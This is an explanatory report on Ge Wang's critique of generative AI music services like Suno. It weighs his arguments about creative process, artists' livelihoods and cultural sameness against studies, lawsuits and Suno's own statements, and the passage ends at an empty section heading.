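# Ge Wang's views on generative AI and human creativity in music and art

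## Ge Wang and his question about music generators

Ge Wang is an associate professor of music and, by courtesy, of computer science at Stanford University. He designs instruments, phone apps and programming languages for making music with computers. He is a critic of generative AI in the arts, which learns patterns from large collections of existing work and produces new text, images or sound. Wang teaches with AI and thinks there should be room for art made by AI, but he objects to the assumption that people want a machine to do the making for them. Since 2019 he has raised this objection by asking audiences, "What do we (really) want from AI?" The question grew out of a conversation he had at a party in 2001.

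### Instruments, apps and an orchestra

As a child, Wang lived with his grandparents in Beijing, where he took up the accordion at seven. He later moved to the United States, where his parents gave him a used electric guitar when he was about 13. He studied computer science at Duke University and then earned a doctorate at Princeton under Perry Cook. Wang told host Russ Altman in Stanford Engineering's *The future of computer music* (2024) that on his first visit to Cook's laboratory, he found Cook playing a coffee mug fitted with sensors as if it were a trumpet. Wang asked whether this could be research, and Cook assured him it was.

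His main work at Princeton was ChucK, a programming language for music, which he dates from 2003 in *Curriculum Vitae* (Wang, 2024). A musician writes code in ChucK, and the computer synthesizes sound from it in real time. The musician decides what to hear and controls precisely when each event happens. Wikipedia's *Music and artificial intelligence* wrongly describes ChucK as software that extracts techniques from existing pieces and synthesizes new pieces from them, which would be close to the machine Wang decided against building.

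In 2008 he co-founded Smule, a company that makes music apps, and designed Ocarina, which turns an iPhone into a flute-like instrument. The player blows into the microphone, covers spots on the screen to choose the pitch and tilts the phone for vibrato, while ChucK, running inside the app, produces the sound. People have downloaded Ocarina more than ten million times, and Smule's apps had reached over 125 million users by the time he stepped down in 2013. Also in 2008, he founded the Stanford Laptop Orchestra, an ensemble of about twenty people who play laptops. Each player has a speaker close by, built from an IKEA salad bowl, so that the sound comes from where the performer sits, as it does with a cello.

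Wang's book *Artful Design* (2018), a manifesto in the form of a photo comic, argues that technology designers should attend to the values underneath a need as well as to the need itself. In 2023 he became an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which has close ties to industry. He makes his criticism as an engineer who has sold music technology to a mass market. He cannot easily object to making music simpler to play, since Ocarina did that, although its players still have to supply the breath and the tune.

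### What a music generator takes in and gives back

A music generator turns a short piece of text into a finished recording. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Finding the Right Note* (2026), someone types a request for an R&B song about grapes and gets back lyrics, melody, a singing voice and accompaniment, with the polish of a studio production. Li Xiaobing, who heads the music AI department at China's Central Conservatory of Music, told Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) in a Chinese-language interview that earlier systems produced only fragments, such as melodies, harmonies or MIDI data (instructions for which notes to play), and a person still had to do a good deal of work on them. Newer systems generate the sound itself, for a whole song. Suno, the company Wang writes about most, launched its web application for generating songs in December 2023, and a rival, Udio, followed in April 2024.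 Liliane-Caroline Demers, introducing an interview with the music researcher François Pachet, likened both to ChatGPT.

### The guitarist's question

In 2001 Wang wanted to build a forerunner of today's music generators. In his application to graduate school, he said he planned to create the world's "most badass algorithmic composition engine", a program that would write music on its own. Late that summer, on the drive to Princeton, he stopped at a house party in Washington, D.C., where a local cover band was playing. The band was good, and he told the guitarist so afterwards.

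The guitarist thanked him and asked what his story was. Wang said he was about to start graduate school in computer science and wanted to build the most advanced automated composition machine in the world. Wang (2025) writes in *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* that the guitarist studied him for a moment and earnestly asked, "What's the point?" Wang had no answer. He grinned and promised to let the guitarist know if he worked it out.

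Wang never tried to build the machine. He could not say what automatic composition was for, so he made ChucK, a tool with which other people could make music and look for the point themselves. He described the abandoned project to Altman as an "oracle that just produces music on demand", and "oracle" has since become his usual word for an AI system that delivers a result on request, as opposed to a tool a person works with. He did think of one answer to the guitarist, that a composition engine would "democratize music-making", but in the essay he dismisses it as hand-wavy. The dismissal is quick, given that access is the most obvious case for such a machine. Someone who can neither play nor sing could have a song of their own.

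Wang has told this story in public at least three times, and the versions differ a little. In an interview for his institute, Stanford HAI's *Ge Wang* (2023), he had a reply of sorts: why make a generative music engine when making music yourself is so joyful? In the podcast and the essay, he says he had no answer then and has none now. All three date from more than twenty years after the party, so they are good evidence of what the episode means to him today, but weaker evidence of what decided his direction in 2001, two years before ChucK.

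### A crisis that has lasted

The exchange led Wang, then a graduate student, to what he calls a "personal crisis of faith", which he says he relished. The faith seems to have been an engineer's belief that an impressive machine needs no further reason to exist. Other people have since built music generators better than anything he could have planned in 2001, but he thinks their success still leaves their purpose unclear. "I think I'm still in crisis," he told Altman, according to Stanford Engineering's transcript of the podcast.

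He also told Altman that the people keenest on generative AI for art seem to be engineers, and that the vast majority of artists he knows never asked for it. This is an impression from his own circle. Wang calls Suno very popular, so many people evidently want something from it. His question then becomes what they want and whether Suno gives it to them.

Wang is in no hurry to answer his question. He tells his students that a good question is powerful because it leads to further questions, and he compares his own with one the ancient Greeks asked, "What is the good life?" His position is honest and also comfortable, because nobody can refute a question. Evidence can bear only on the claims he makes while asking it, about why people make music and what happens to them when they stop.

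### "What do we (really) want from AI?"

In October 2019, Wang and the artist Stephanie Dinkins gave a keynote at an HAI conference on ethics and policy with the guitarist's question as its title, "What Do We (Really) Want from AI?" The phrase does not appear again in the list of talks on his Artful Design website until April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. From then through December, it appears in the titles of thirteen talks and events, including a keynote for a songwriting contest at Berkeley and another for museum leaders in Washington. Wang was therefore asking the question well before Suno had a product, but demand for talks about it grew in 2023.

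The new wording also widened the question, which the guitarist had asked one student about one machine. "We" includes everyone who will have to live with the technology, and "really" suggests that what people ask for may differ from what they would want if they thought about it.

On 24 May 2023, Wang moderated a panel at a symposium, Stanford HAI's *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2023), where artists, lawyers and technologists discussed copyright, work and the nature of art. His panel, with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Golan Levin, discussed how to judge aesthetic value "when AI Meets Art". The agenda from Stanford HAI lists no talk by Wang. On 24 October he gave a talk called "Music & AI: What Do We (Really) Want?" at the autumn conference, Stanford HAI's *New Horizons in Generative AI* (2023). This is probably the talk he recommends in his 2025 essay, where he describes it only as one given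 at an HAI conference on AI and creativity.

In the interview of 7 November 2023, which introduced him as HAI's new associate director, Wang questioned the institute itself. He said it had hundreds of millions of dollars behind it and that its corporate and academic interests were increasingly aligned. He wanted it to examine two premises that many of its researchers take for granted: that people should automate whatever they can, and that optimization is the highest virtue in engineering. He proposed human well-being as the goal instead. Asked for an example of a researcher who had stepped away from AI for a humanistic reason, he gave himself as the example and told the story of the guitarist.

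### OffScript and its two definitions

The longest public treatment of the question is a series of live conversations Wang hosted with Vanessa Parli, HAI's managing director of programs and external engagement. The institute first called it a "vodcast" and later OffScript. It began on 4 October 2023 as a pilot of three episodes, with an audience in the room and online. In the second, on 8 November, the computer scientist James Landay and the historian Jessica Riskin discussed the research world. In the third, on 13 December, the hosts interviewed Srinija Srinivasan about the creative world. Two more episodes followed in 2024, on early childhood education in March and on the humanities in September.

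A preamble on the event page for the first episode, Stanford HAI's *What Do We (Really) Want from AI?* (2023), explains the hosts' aims. It describes Stanford as a bubble whose members reach for more technology because that is what they know, although the world's problems are seldom problems of too little technology. It gives a working definition of intelligence as "having the means to achieve what you desire" and of wisdom as the ability to examine those desires and the ways of satisfying them.

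By these definitions, a music generator adds to intelligence because it gives a person who desires a song the means to have one. Whether that person wanted a song or wanted to become someone who can write one is a matter of wisdom, as is the guitarist's question. Many AI researchers could readily accept the first definition, since it is close to what they mean by intelligence, which is success in reaching goals. The second definition gives no standard for judging a desire, so two people might examine theirs with equal care and reach opposite conclusions about Suno. Wang and Parli reused both definitions for the Stanford HAI episode on the creative world.

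### The record of his statements, 2019 to 2026

Wang's fullest written statement of his views is his January 2025 essay, in which he argues that the making is much of the point of art. The podcast with Altman is nearly as good a source because a full transcript exists. Stanford's page gives no date for the episode, but two podcast directories, Play Podcasts and Fountain, list it under 29 March 2024. That date fits the age of Wang's daughter, who is a little over two months old in the recording and has just turned one in the January 2025 essay.

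Later that year he spoke for about fifty minutes about using AI without giving in to it on *Making human music in an AI world* (2024), an episode of the technology podcast The Vergecast. In May 2025 he gave a talk on his question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The abstract, in MIT Media Lab's *What Do We (Really) Want from AI?* (2025), repeats much of the abstract for a 2023 talk at the Stanford Humanities Center, including the contrast between AI as an oracle and AI as a tool for creative expression.

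In January 2026, *Stanford Daily* student columnist Feng (2026) reported in *Counterpoints* on a conversation in which Wang sounded surer of himself. "What makes life interesting are the hard things," he said, and he described his research center as a "rebel alliance" with room for everything, including AI in music. He was also writing a new book about education and the sublime. The column gets the title of his 2025 essay wrong, so its quotations may not be exact.

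| Date | Statement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2019 | *Humans in the Loop*, on interactive AI systems | Essay by Wang |
| 29 October 2019 | "What Do We (Really) Want from AI?", with Stephanie Dinkins | Keynote |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | OffScript, five episodes with Vanessa Parli | Live conversations with a written preamble |
| 24 October 2023 | "Music & AI: What Do We (Really) Want?" | Conference talk |
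| 7 November 2023 | Interview with Stanford HAI | Published questions and answers |
| 29 March 2024 | Podcast with Russ Altman for Stanford Engineering | Full transcript |
| 17 November 2024 | Interview on The Vergecast | Audio |
| 24 January 2025 | *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* | Essay by Wang |
| 8 May 2025 | Seminar at the MIT Media Lab | Talk with a written abstract |
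| 6 January 2026 | Column by Feng | Reported by a student journalist, with quotations |

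## Why he thinks the making matters as well as the result

In January 2025, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said on the venture capital podcast *The Twenty Minute VC* that most people "don't enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". Wang had already been questioning this attitude, and he opened his essay of 24 January with the remark. He answers that the making, including the parts people do not enjoy at the time, is a large part of what they want from music.

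### Shulman's remark and Wang's answer

On the podcast, Shulman said that people are kept out of music because making it takes a lot of time and requires getting very good at an instrument or at production software. He wanted to build something that would give a billion people "the joys of creating music", not just make existing musicians ten percent faster, according to MusicRadar's *It’s not really enjoyable to make music now*. Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025) adds that he expected taste to matter more in art and skill to matter much less. He evidently thought there was joy in making music, but that most people had to practice too long before they could feel it.

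Wang quotes only the one sentence and grants that it is partly true. Musicians spend far more time practicing than performing, gamers choose very difficult games, and hikers put up with blisters and mosquitoes. He argues that they carry on because the process and its challenges often make the activity meaningful. He compares Suno to a company that tells mountaineers climbing is unpleasant and then sells them helicopter tickets to the summit. He also imagines someone "playing" a hard video game by handing over the controller and calling out suggestions from the couch. He says this might be fun, but it is a different experience from playing.

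Shulman had also brought up video games on the podcast, but for the opposite purpose. He said nobody half-plays a game the way people half-listen to background music, and he wanted music to be as absorbing as games. Both men want people to do more than listen, but they disagree about whether using Suno counts as taking an active part in making music.

Shulman backed away from his wording almost at once. On 13 January he wrote on X that he had expressed the idea badly and had not meant to discourage anyone from learning music, as Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised* (2025) reported. A year later he told the Associated Press, "Clearly, I wish I had said different words." In the same interview, published in WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), he explained that perfecting music takes many repetitions and that not every minute of them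 is enjoyable. That explanation is close to Wang's own point about practice rooms. In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, he said that creating is itself the entertainment on Suno. Like Wang in 2024, he compared making music with cooking, which people enjoy even when a restaurant would feed them better.

In his essay, Wang does not separate three claims that need different evidence: that difficulty is part of the reward, that people discover what they are making by making it, and that skills weaken when people stop using them.

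### Difficulty as part of the reward

Wang holds that making things is rewarding because of its challenges, not in spite of them. This requires that people freely choose difficult activities, which they plainly do, and that the difficulty itself adds to the reward. His examples show only the first. A hiker may value the view, the company and the exercise and merely tolerate the blisters, in which case better boots would improve the hike. The examples also come from people who kept going, whereas someone who gave up the guitar after a month met the same difficulty and found no reward in it.

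The claim would be false if people who made comparable things with less struggle found them just as rewarding. Wang's easy-to-play Ocarina suggests that some difficulty can be removed without losing much, so he needs to say which difficulties matter. He comes closest in Feng's column, where he speaks of "virtuous labor" and says that a good tool requires time, practice and patience. But he also calls the arduous path "the only path" there, which would rule out Ocarina as well as Suno.

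A recent study of creative work in general partly supports his view. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 250 British adults to recall one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate both experiences on seven-point scales. They reported feeling more authentic when they worked alone, with an average of 6.21 against 4.97 with AI. They also reported more positive feeling (5.47 against 4.56) and more motivation to create for its own sake (4.81 against 4.21).

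Carson and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap in authenticity. Perceived effort accounted statistically for 0.16 points of it, and the maker's feeling that the work contained love accounted for 0.51. Struggle may therefore matter less than caring about the work, which is a weaker claim than Wang's. However, people may turn to AI for the projects they care about least, which would by itself produce part of the gap.

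### Finding out what the work is by making it

In 1966 the composer John Cage wrote that we need a computer that "increases the work for us to do" instead of saving labor. Wang learned of the line from Nick Shaheed, a doctoral student at Stanford's computer music center, who discussed it in his qualifying exam in 2024. Shaheed wants more work partly because he enjoys it. He also says he starts with the seed of an idea, tries it out and changes it, unlike the Mozart of the film *Amadeus*, who writes down pieces already complete in his head. Shaheed builds the piece from these efforts, and he says that without them the result would be very different and probably worse.

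Wang concludes that people realize what they are trying to say while they are making something. This is his strongest argument because it concerns the finished work as well as the pleasure of making it, so it applies even to a songwriter who hates the process. Suppose she gives a generator a description of a breakup song. Her prompt contains what she already knew about the song. If the generator then chooses the words, melody and chords, she never makes the choices that might have shown her the song was really about her mother.

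The argument assumes that working on the material changes a maker's ideas more than choosing among finished versions does. It would fail if people who started from generated drafts rethought their intentions as much as people who worked by hand.

Fu, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*, found some evidence for each side. They interviewed nine of the twenty undergraduates on a ten-week course in which teams of novices used AI tools to produce and release three songs each. The students skipped most of the usual preparation and went straight to generating. One said that AI could lead people to throw away ideas that would have been good if developed. Another estimated that AI's first output determined 70 or 80 percent of a song.

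The students also did a lot of choosing among outputs and reworking them. One team ran Suno about fifty times before choosing a melody, and one student spent four to five hours editing chords. People can learn what they want by rejecting options, but Fu and colleagues observed that the students often knew too little about music to judge the options and settled for whatever sounded good.

### Skills left unused

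Wang expects prompting to become a new "muscle" and asks which other muscles will atrophy. He adds that a life of frictionless convenience could leave individuals and cultures stagnant. For individuals, the worry holds only if they use a generator instead of practicing, and if prompting does not exercise the same skills. A study could refute it by following new Suno users for several years and finding that they played, sang and wrote at least as much as before.

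The nearest evidence comes from outside music. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students performed better with ChatGPT but retained less and felt less ownership of their work. That is a failure to learn rather than a loss of existing skill, but it may be the more relevant danger. A Suno user who has never played an instrument has little musical skill to lose and might never acquire any. Somewhat reassuringly, many of the novices in the ten-week course had decided by the end to rely more on themselves next time.

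### The sandwich and the finger snap

Wang does not think every process is worth keeping. He told Altman on the Stanford Engineering podcast that some days he would gladly tell his kitchen to make him a sandwich, while other days he wants to gather the ingredients and make a mess.

He then proposed a thought experiment based on Thanos, the Marvel villain who remakes the universe by snapping his fingers. If a snap could make generative AI deliver better tools against climate change, or wider access to housing, food, sanitation and education, Wang might be inclined to snap. He would be much more hesitant to do so for human creativity, things people value for the experience, or education. Education is on both lists because students can be glad to be given access to a school but still have to do the learning themselves.

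The test is whether people would lose anything they value if they got the result without making it. It works well for housing, since a family that needs a home seldom minds not building it. It works less well for a whole category such as creativity because, as the sandwich example shows, the same activity can be a chore one day and a pleasure another. Likewise, a parent who needs a birthday song by four o'clock may want only the song, and Wang's example gives no reason to object. He could reply that people who always order songs may never discover that they would have liked writing one. That is a reason to try writing songs, but a weak reason to object to the birthday song.

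### People who would otherwise make no music

The helicopter comparison assumes that the passenger could have walked. Shulman's best argument is about people who could not, or who tried and gave up. On 20VC he said he wanted "way more participants" in music, which he thought very few people had real access to. *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026) is a guest post on Hypebot by someone who kept lyrics in a notebook for three decades before AI turned them into songs. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that his favorite example is a poet who made songs from a decade of her poems under the stage name Xania Monet. One student in the ten-week course said they would never have made a song without AI.

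These cases count against Wang's dismissal of wider access as a reason to build a generator, but less against his argument about process. The lyricist and the poet had already spent years making something, and they used a generator for the parts they could not do themselves, much as a songwriter might hire a band. His objection applies more strongly to someone who types one line and accepts whatever comes back.

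A generator also doesn't stop anyone from practicing. Shulman says he still plays music almost every day. Wang could answer that a convenient substitute changes habits without forbidding anything, as cars did with walking. This is plausible, but the essay has no evidence that people who use generators play less.

### What a Suno user can control in 2026

In the essay, Wang sums up prompt-based services such as Suno as "describe what you have in mind and AI will create it for you". By late 2026, this describes only the quickest way to use Suno. Constantin (2026) reported in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that the company launched a new generation of models in September. Inferse's *How to Use Suno to Make and Refine a Song* (2026), published in October, explains how to compare drafts, edit sections and lyrics, extend or crop a song, add fades and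 work with stems (separate tracks for parts such as the voice or drums).

Users can also sing to steer the music, upload a reference track, or have a song use their own voice, according to TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman* (2026). The Associated Press watched Shulman and a Suno researcher type a few words, including "Afrobeat", "flute" and a tempo. They got back a track with a promising flute line and percussion that needed work, then turned to the editing tools.

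Listening, judging and revising in this way is a process, more like a record producer's work than watching a game from the couch. Someone who sings a melody also supplies a tune, not just a description. But Suno doesn't require any of this effort. On its home page, *AI Music Generator*, visitors can start with a simple prompt or use "pro editing tools", and a person who stops after the prompt still gets a finished song. Suno therefore falls short of the standard Wang gave Feng.

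Shulman says that 90 percent of Suno's daily users create something. The figure does not show how much of the making they do, because someone who types one line and someone who edits for a week would presumably both count.

### Control and the feeling that a song is one's own

In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, an experiment by Wenting He (2026) varied how much of the music AI wrote. The participants were 162 university students in China, half with at least six years of musical training and half with no more than two. Each had twenty minutes to make a thirty-second piece on a cyberpunk theme. One group got only chord suggestions or short continuations from AI and wrote the rest. Another got phrases and rhythms from AI to rework. For a third group, AI wrote the whole piece from a prompt, and the students could make one small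 edit. Afterwards, the students rated on seven-point scales how much the piece felt like their own (ownership) and how much they had felt in control of making it (agency).

| Average rating | AI suggests | AI writes phrases | AI writes the whole piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, trained students | 5.23 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Ownership, novices | 4.92 | 4.57 | 4.03 |
| Agency, trained students | 5.18 | 4.63 | 3.45 |
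| Agency, novices | 4.96 | 4.48 | 3.92 |

Both ratings fell as AI did more, and they fell further among trained students. Students who reported less mental effort also tended to feel less ownership. This supports Wang's view that handing over the making changes how a person relates to the result. Novices' ratings fell too, which suggests that trained musicians' pride is only part of the reason. However, the students worked on a set theme in a single short session, and every group used some AI. Wenting He also did not measure whether they enjoyed the task or wanted to make more music, which matters most for the claim about difficulty.

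The third group's conditions resemble typing a prompt into Suno and stopping there. Reworking generated phrases is closer to what Suno's editing tools allow. It reduced ownership modestly, by about half a point for trained students and a third of a point for novices.

In *Beyond prompt engineering*, Tong (2026) surveyed 355 non-music students on a composition course that required them to edit a text-to-music tool's output. More than three-quarters had never composed before. Those who found the AI more supportive also tended to report more creative confidence, absorption, engagement and ownership. Tong suggests that AI need not alienate learners if they have to work on its output. The survey cannot establish this, because every student had to edit and each answered only once, at the end of the course.

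Even writing the prompt may matter. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found in experiments that people could feel more ownership of an AI-written story when the software encouraged them to write a longer prompt.

In *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation*, Krol, Llano and McCormack (2025) gave musicians a tool that produces variations on their own material. The musicians often said they had felt in control throughout, but they disagreed about who owned the result, and one credited the software with 10 percent of the song. They all had to write some music themselves first, because the software could only vary what they gave it.

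## What he fears for artists, listeners and culture

Besides the person who types the prompt, Wang worries about the musicians whose recordings the generators learned from and the people who will live with the music they produce. On the Stanford Engineering podcast, Altman asked which concerns about generative AI worried him most. "Kind of like all of the above," Wang said, and then discussed three in increasing order of seriousness. The first is that companies train on artists' work without consent or pay. The second is that artists may lose their livelihoods. The third is that something "far more generic and far less interesting" may replace them, and that the world may accept it because it makes somebody a lot of money.

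### Training without consent or pay

Wang calls it a "huge ethical concern" that the artists whose recordings trained the generators neither consented nor were paid. He says little more about it on the podcast. Courts are now considering the legal questions.

In June 2024, record companies sued Suno in a federal court in Massachusetts over 560 recordings. They say Suno downloaded their music from YouTube and trained its models on it. Suno's defense is fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, while Universal and Sony are still suing. In September 2026, Suno launched v6, a generation of models it developed with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe. According to Constantin, Suno will retire all its earlier models, as it had agreed with Warner.

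Universal and Sony were not satisfied with the new models and filed a second suit on 18 September, which lists 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. On 30 October, Suno asked the judge to pause this suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The motions that could decide the first case without a trial are not due until 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

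In November, owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also filed separate suits against Suno in California. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that they accuse Suno of exploiting the artists' voices and likenesses and want hundreds of millions of dollars. In Germany, Suno has been in a dispute with GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reported that Suno disagrees with a Munich court's ruling in that dispute and may appeal.

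Wang's complaint is ethical, so these cases will not fully settle it. He could still call Suno's training wrong even if a court found that it was fair use. He asks for the artists' consent, but Suno has made its deals with companies, so licenses meet his complaint only if the musicians also agree to them. Musicians are already fighting over such deals through their union, the American Federation of Musicians, which sued Warner and Universal in June 2026 over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

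### Lost livelihoods

Wang mentions livelihoods only briefly, before turning to a worry he considers worse. Generated music has found an audience. Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds* lists several successes. The AI country acts Cain Walker and Breaking Rust topped digital sales charts, an AI rock band called Velvet Sundown passed a million streams on Spotify, and Xania Monet, the R&B avatar that a poet created for her AI-made songs, reached a Billboard radio chart. These successes do not show how much human musicians lost, since someone who streams a generated song may still play as many human-made songs as before.

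Impersonation does more obvious harm. In March 2026, Sony Music said it had asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 songs by fraudsters who used generative AI to imitate its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

In court, the record companies make a version of Wang's argument that they call market dilution. Roughly, they claim that large amounts of generated music can reduce demand for the recordings an AI company trained on, even if no generated song copies any of them. According to PayAuthors, Suno says the first case may decide whether this theory holds. If it does, the effect on musicians' income that concerns Wang will also matter legally.

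### Whether artists asked for it

Wang said that most artists he knows never asked for generative AI. The people he knows probably include a larger share of experimental musicians and academics than the profession as a whole. He also said that most artists who do work with AI use it to comment on technology.

Wang has some wider support. More than 1,800 independent artists back class actions that accuse Suno and Udio of attacking the music community's "most vulnerable and valuable members", according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). However, these artists chose to support a lawsuit, so they can't be treated as representative of musicians in general. On the other side, Carnegie Mellon University reports that the successful singer Teddy Swims has praised AI tools for saving artists time and has considered reworking a generated song to sound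 like himself, but he is only one artist.

A good survey would ask musicians separately whether they use AI generators and whether they are glad the generators exist. A producer might use one every day because competitors do, and still wish nobody had built it. Another might like the tool and object only to its being trained on artists' work without paying them.

The remark that artists did not ask for generators is also awkward for Wang, because in his essay he cheerfully describes himself as someone who invents "things that nobody asked for" and gives Ocarina as his first example. Few people ask for an instrument before it exists, so the objection is weak by itself. He would need to show that artists do not want generators now that they have tried them.

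### Replacement by something more generic

Wang's worst fear combines two claims: that generated music is duller than what it replaces, and that people will accept it anyway.

The Carnegie Mellon study is relevant to the first claim. Jose Oros, a doctoral student, and his colleagues asked 140 musically trained people to write a fifteen-second melody on a small piano keyboard. Some, chosen at random, could use Udio to generate tunes from text prompts for inspiration. Other people then rated the melodies for creativity, enjoyment and musicality. The melodies written with AI were slower and had fewer notes, and listeners judged them less creative.

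Participants were randomly assigned Udio, so the result is unlikely to mean only that less inventive musicians prefer AI. But the university's article does not give the size of the difference, which could be small. The headline says that humans still lead in creativity, but people wrote the melodies in both groups, so the study compares people with a generator to people without one, on a very short task. It also had people rate how creative the melodies were, which doesn't show how much they resembled one another, and a culture can become uniform even if each work in it gets good ratings.

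This seems to happen in writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI raised the rated creativity of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. It also cites research in which collections of AI-written texts introduced new content more slowly than collections of human writing, even when the researchers changed the prompts to encourage variety. Readers might not notice this loss of variety from a single story, which makes Wang's fear of a contented but duller culture more plausible.

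### The pull toward pop and rock

The best evidence of sameness in generated music comes from Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias beyond Borders*. They assembled profiles of about 9,300 artists from 79 countries and had a language model write lyrics and a description of each artist's style. They gave these to four commercial generators (Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion), which produced about 73,000 tracks. They then used software to measure how much the generated music differed from real recordings by the same artists.

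The generators did worse on music from parts of the world with less music available for training. By one measure, Suno's music was nearly twice as far from the real music for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. For five of the six regional genres that the generators imitated worst, Mureka's versions were closer to real pop and rock than to real music in the requested genre. Suno's opera was closer to real pop than to real opera, and its ghazals (a form of sung poetry from South and West Asia) were closer to real pop than to real ghazals.

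Shulman has a technical reason to expect more variety. He told Sequoia Capital that if you tell a model there are twelve tones, "it will only ever produce those 12 tones". Suno models raw sound instead of building in music theory, so its design doesn't confine it to Western scales. The ghazals suggest that this design is not enough to ensure variety, probably because a generator still tends toward the kinds of music most common in its training data.

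The study supports Wang more directly than the melodies do, but it has limits. In the spring of 2025, Solak and colleagues tested version 4 of Suno, which the company has agreed to retire, and nobody edited the results. A singer who knows the ghazal tradition could reject a version that sounds like pop and try again, while someone new to it might not hear the problem. A generator may therefore flatten a tradition more when outsiders use it than when the tradition's own musicians do.

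### Why people might accept it

Wang's second claim is that the world "might be okay with" generic music. Solak and colleagues mention large evaluation studies in which people rated music from commercial generators above real music. Together with the chart successes, this suggests that many listeners would not insist on a human musician. They may simply like the songs, so the evidence does not show that they are settling for something worse.

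Much commercial music was formulaic before AI could generate it, as Wang seems to recognize when he likens Suno to the recording industry. He needs to show that generators make the problem worse. They could, because generated music is cheap, and a company that needs background music may stop hiring composers who might have surprised it. But the low cost also allows people to make songs that no record company would have paid for, including songs meant for a single listener.

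Wang is right that generated music is making somebody money, at least in company valuations. In his essay, he was sad that companies like Suno dominate the public's idea of AI in the arts, and noted that Suno had raised another $125 million. In June 2026, Suno raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November, according to Reuters. That valuation seems to have held since. In late November, ElevenLabs, a rival AI audio company, was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $33 billion, roughly six times Suno's, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (2026).

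Record companies want a share of this business, too. In May 2026, Universal agreed to let Spotify subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of its artists, while it was still suing Suno. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, reported on real uses for generated songs but found it less clear that these uses could sustain a business worth billions.

### Creators or consumers

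Wang also argues in his essay that the recording industry turned creative expression into a commodity for passive consumption, and that companies like Suno are doing the same with new technology. He says it is therefore in Suno's "core interest" to steer people away from making things and toward convenience. In his view, Suno tries to eliminate the effort of producing a song and of imagining anything beyond a vague idea to type into a prompt. He concludes that Suno is creating "a new generation of consumers", though it claims to offer tools for creating art.

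Suno's claim that 90 percent of its daily users create something suggests nearly the opposite. One of its investors, Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, says that Suno's real business is a new habit of making music just for oneself, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*. The uses that Goldman describes, from birthday songs to tributes for people in hospice care, also involve more than passive listening, because someone wanted to give a song to a particular person.

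This counts against Wang's picture of passive consumption, although Suno and its investor have an interest in calling users creators. Data on how long people work on a song, how many versions they reject and whether they later take up an instrument would show more clearly than the 90 percent figure whether Suno turns people into musicians.

Wang's account of Suno's interests is also too simple. He assumes that the song requiring the least effort sells best. That may be true for a parent who needs a birthday song, but someone who makes music for fun may pay more for a tool that keeps them busy all evening. Video game companies make money this way. If making music is the entertainment, as Shulman says, Suno has a commercial reason to leave some of the work to the user.

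A narrower version of the argument holds up better. People who make songs with Suno can be creators and still depend on the company for nearly everything they can do. For example, someone may have spent a year learning how to get a certain sound from one of Suno's older models, which the company will retire under an agreement with Warner that the person had no say in. A guitarist whose guitar maker goes out of business still has the guitar and can still play it.

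### Disposable songs and the people behind them

According to a machine-made summary of The Vergecast interview, Wang has two further worries: that people soon lose interest in things they made without effort, and that knowing who made a work, and why, is part of its value. The summary is weak evidence of what he said, but he expressed something close to the second worry in his conversation with Feng. Anyone can ask AI for piano music, he said, but "it doesn't have you, your history or your memories". He also recalled the noodles his grandmother made him in Beijing, in which he tastes his family's history. They would mean less to him if a stranger made them from the same recipe.

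Listeners seem to care who made a piece of music. Music Business Worldwide reports that researchers Wu and Holmes found people engage less deeply with music labeled as AI-made, even if a human made it. This supports Wang's view that a work's origin affects how people experience it, though the effect depended on what listeners believed about the origin. A generated song with an invented human author might therefore move people as much as one made by a human, at least until they found out. This gives listeners a reason to want honest labels, which ASCAP, an American society that collects royalties for songwriters, has sought since 2023.

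The worry about disposable songs is harder to apply to every generated song. Many are probably forgotten within a day, but so are many birthday songs that people make up without AI. A family may keep a generated hospice tribute for years because of the person it commemorates. The song's history comes from whoever asked for it and chose what it should say, even if Suno supplied the voice and the tune.

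## What he would have AI do in music instead

By 2019, Wang was proposing that people play AI as they would an instrument. Since 2023 he has taught a Stanford course in which students build such instruments. His proposal starts from a complaint about how engineers measure progress.

### The Turing trap

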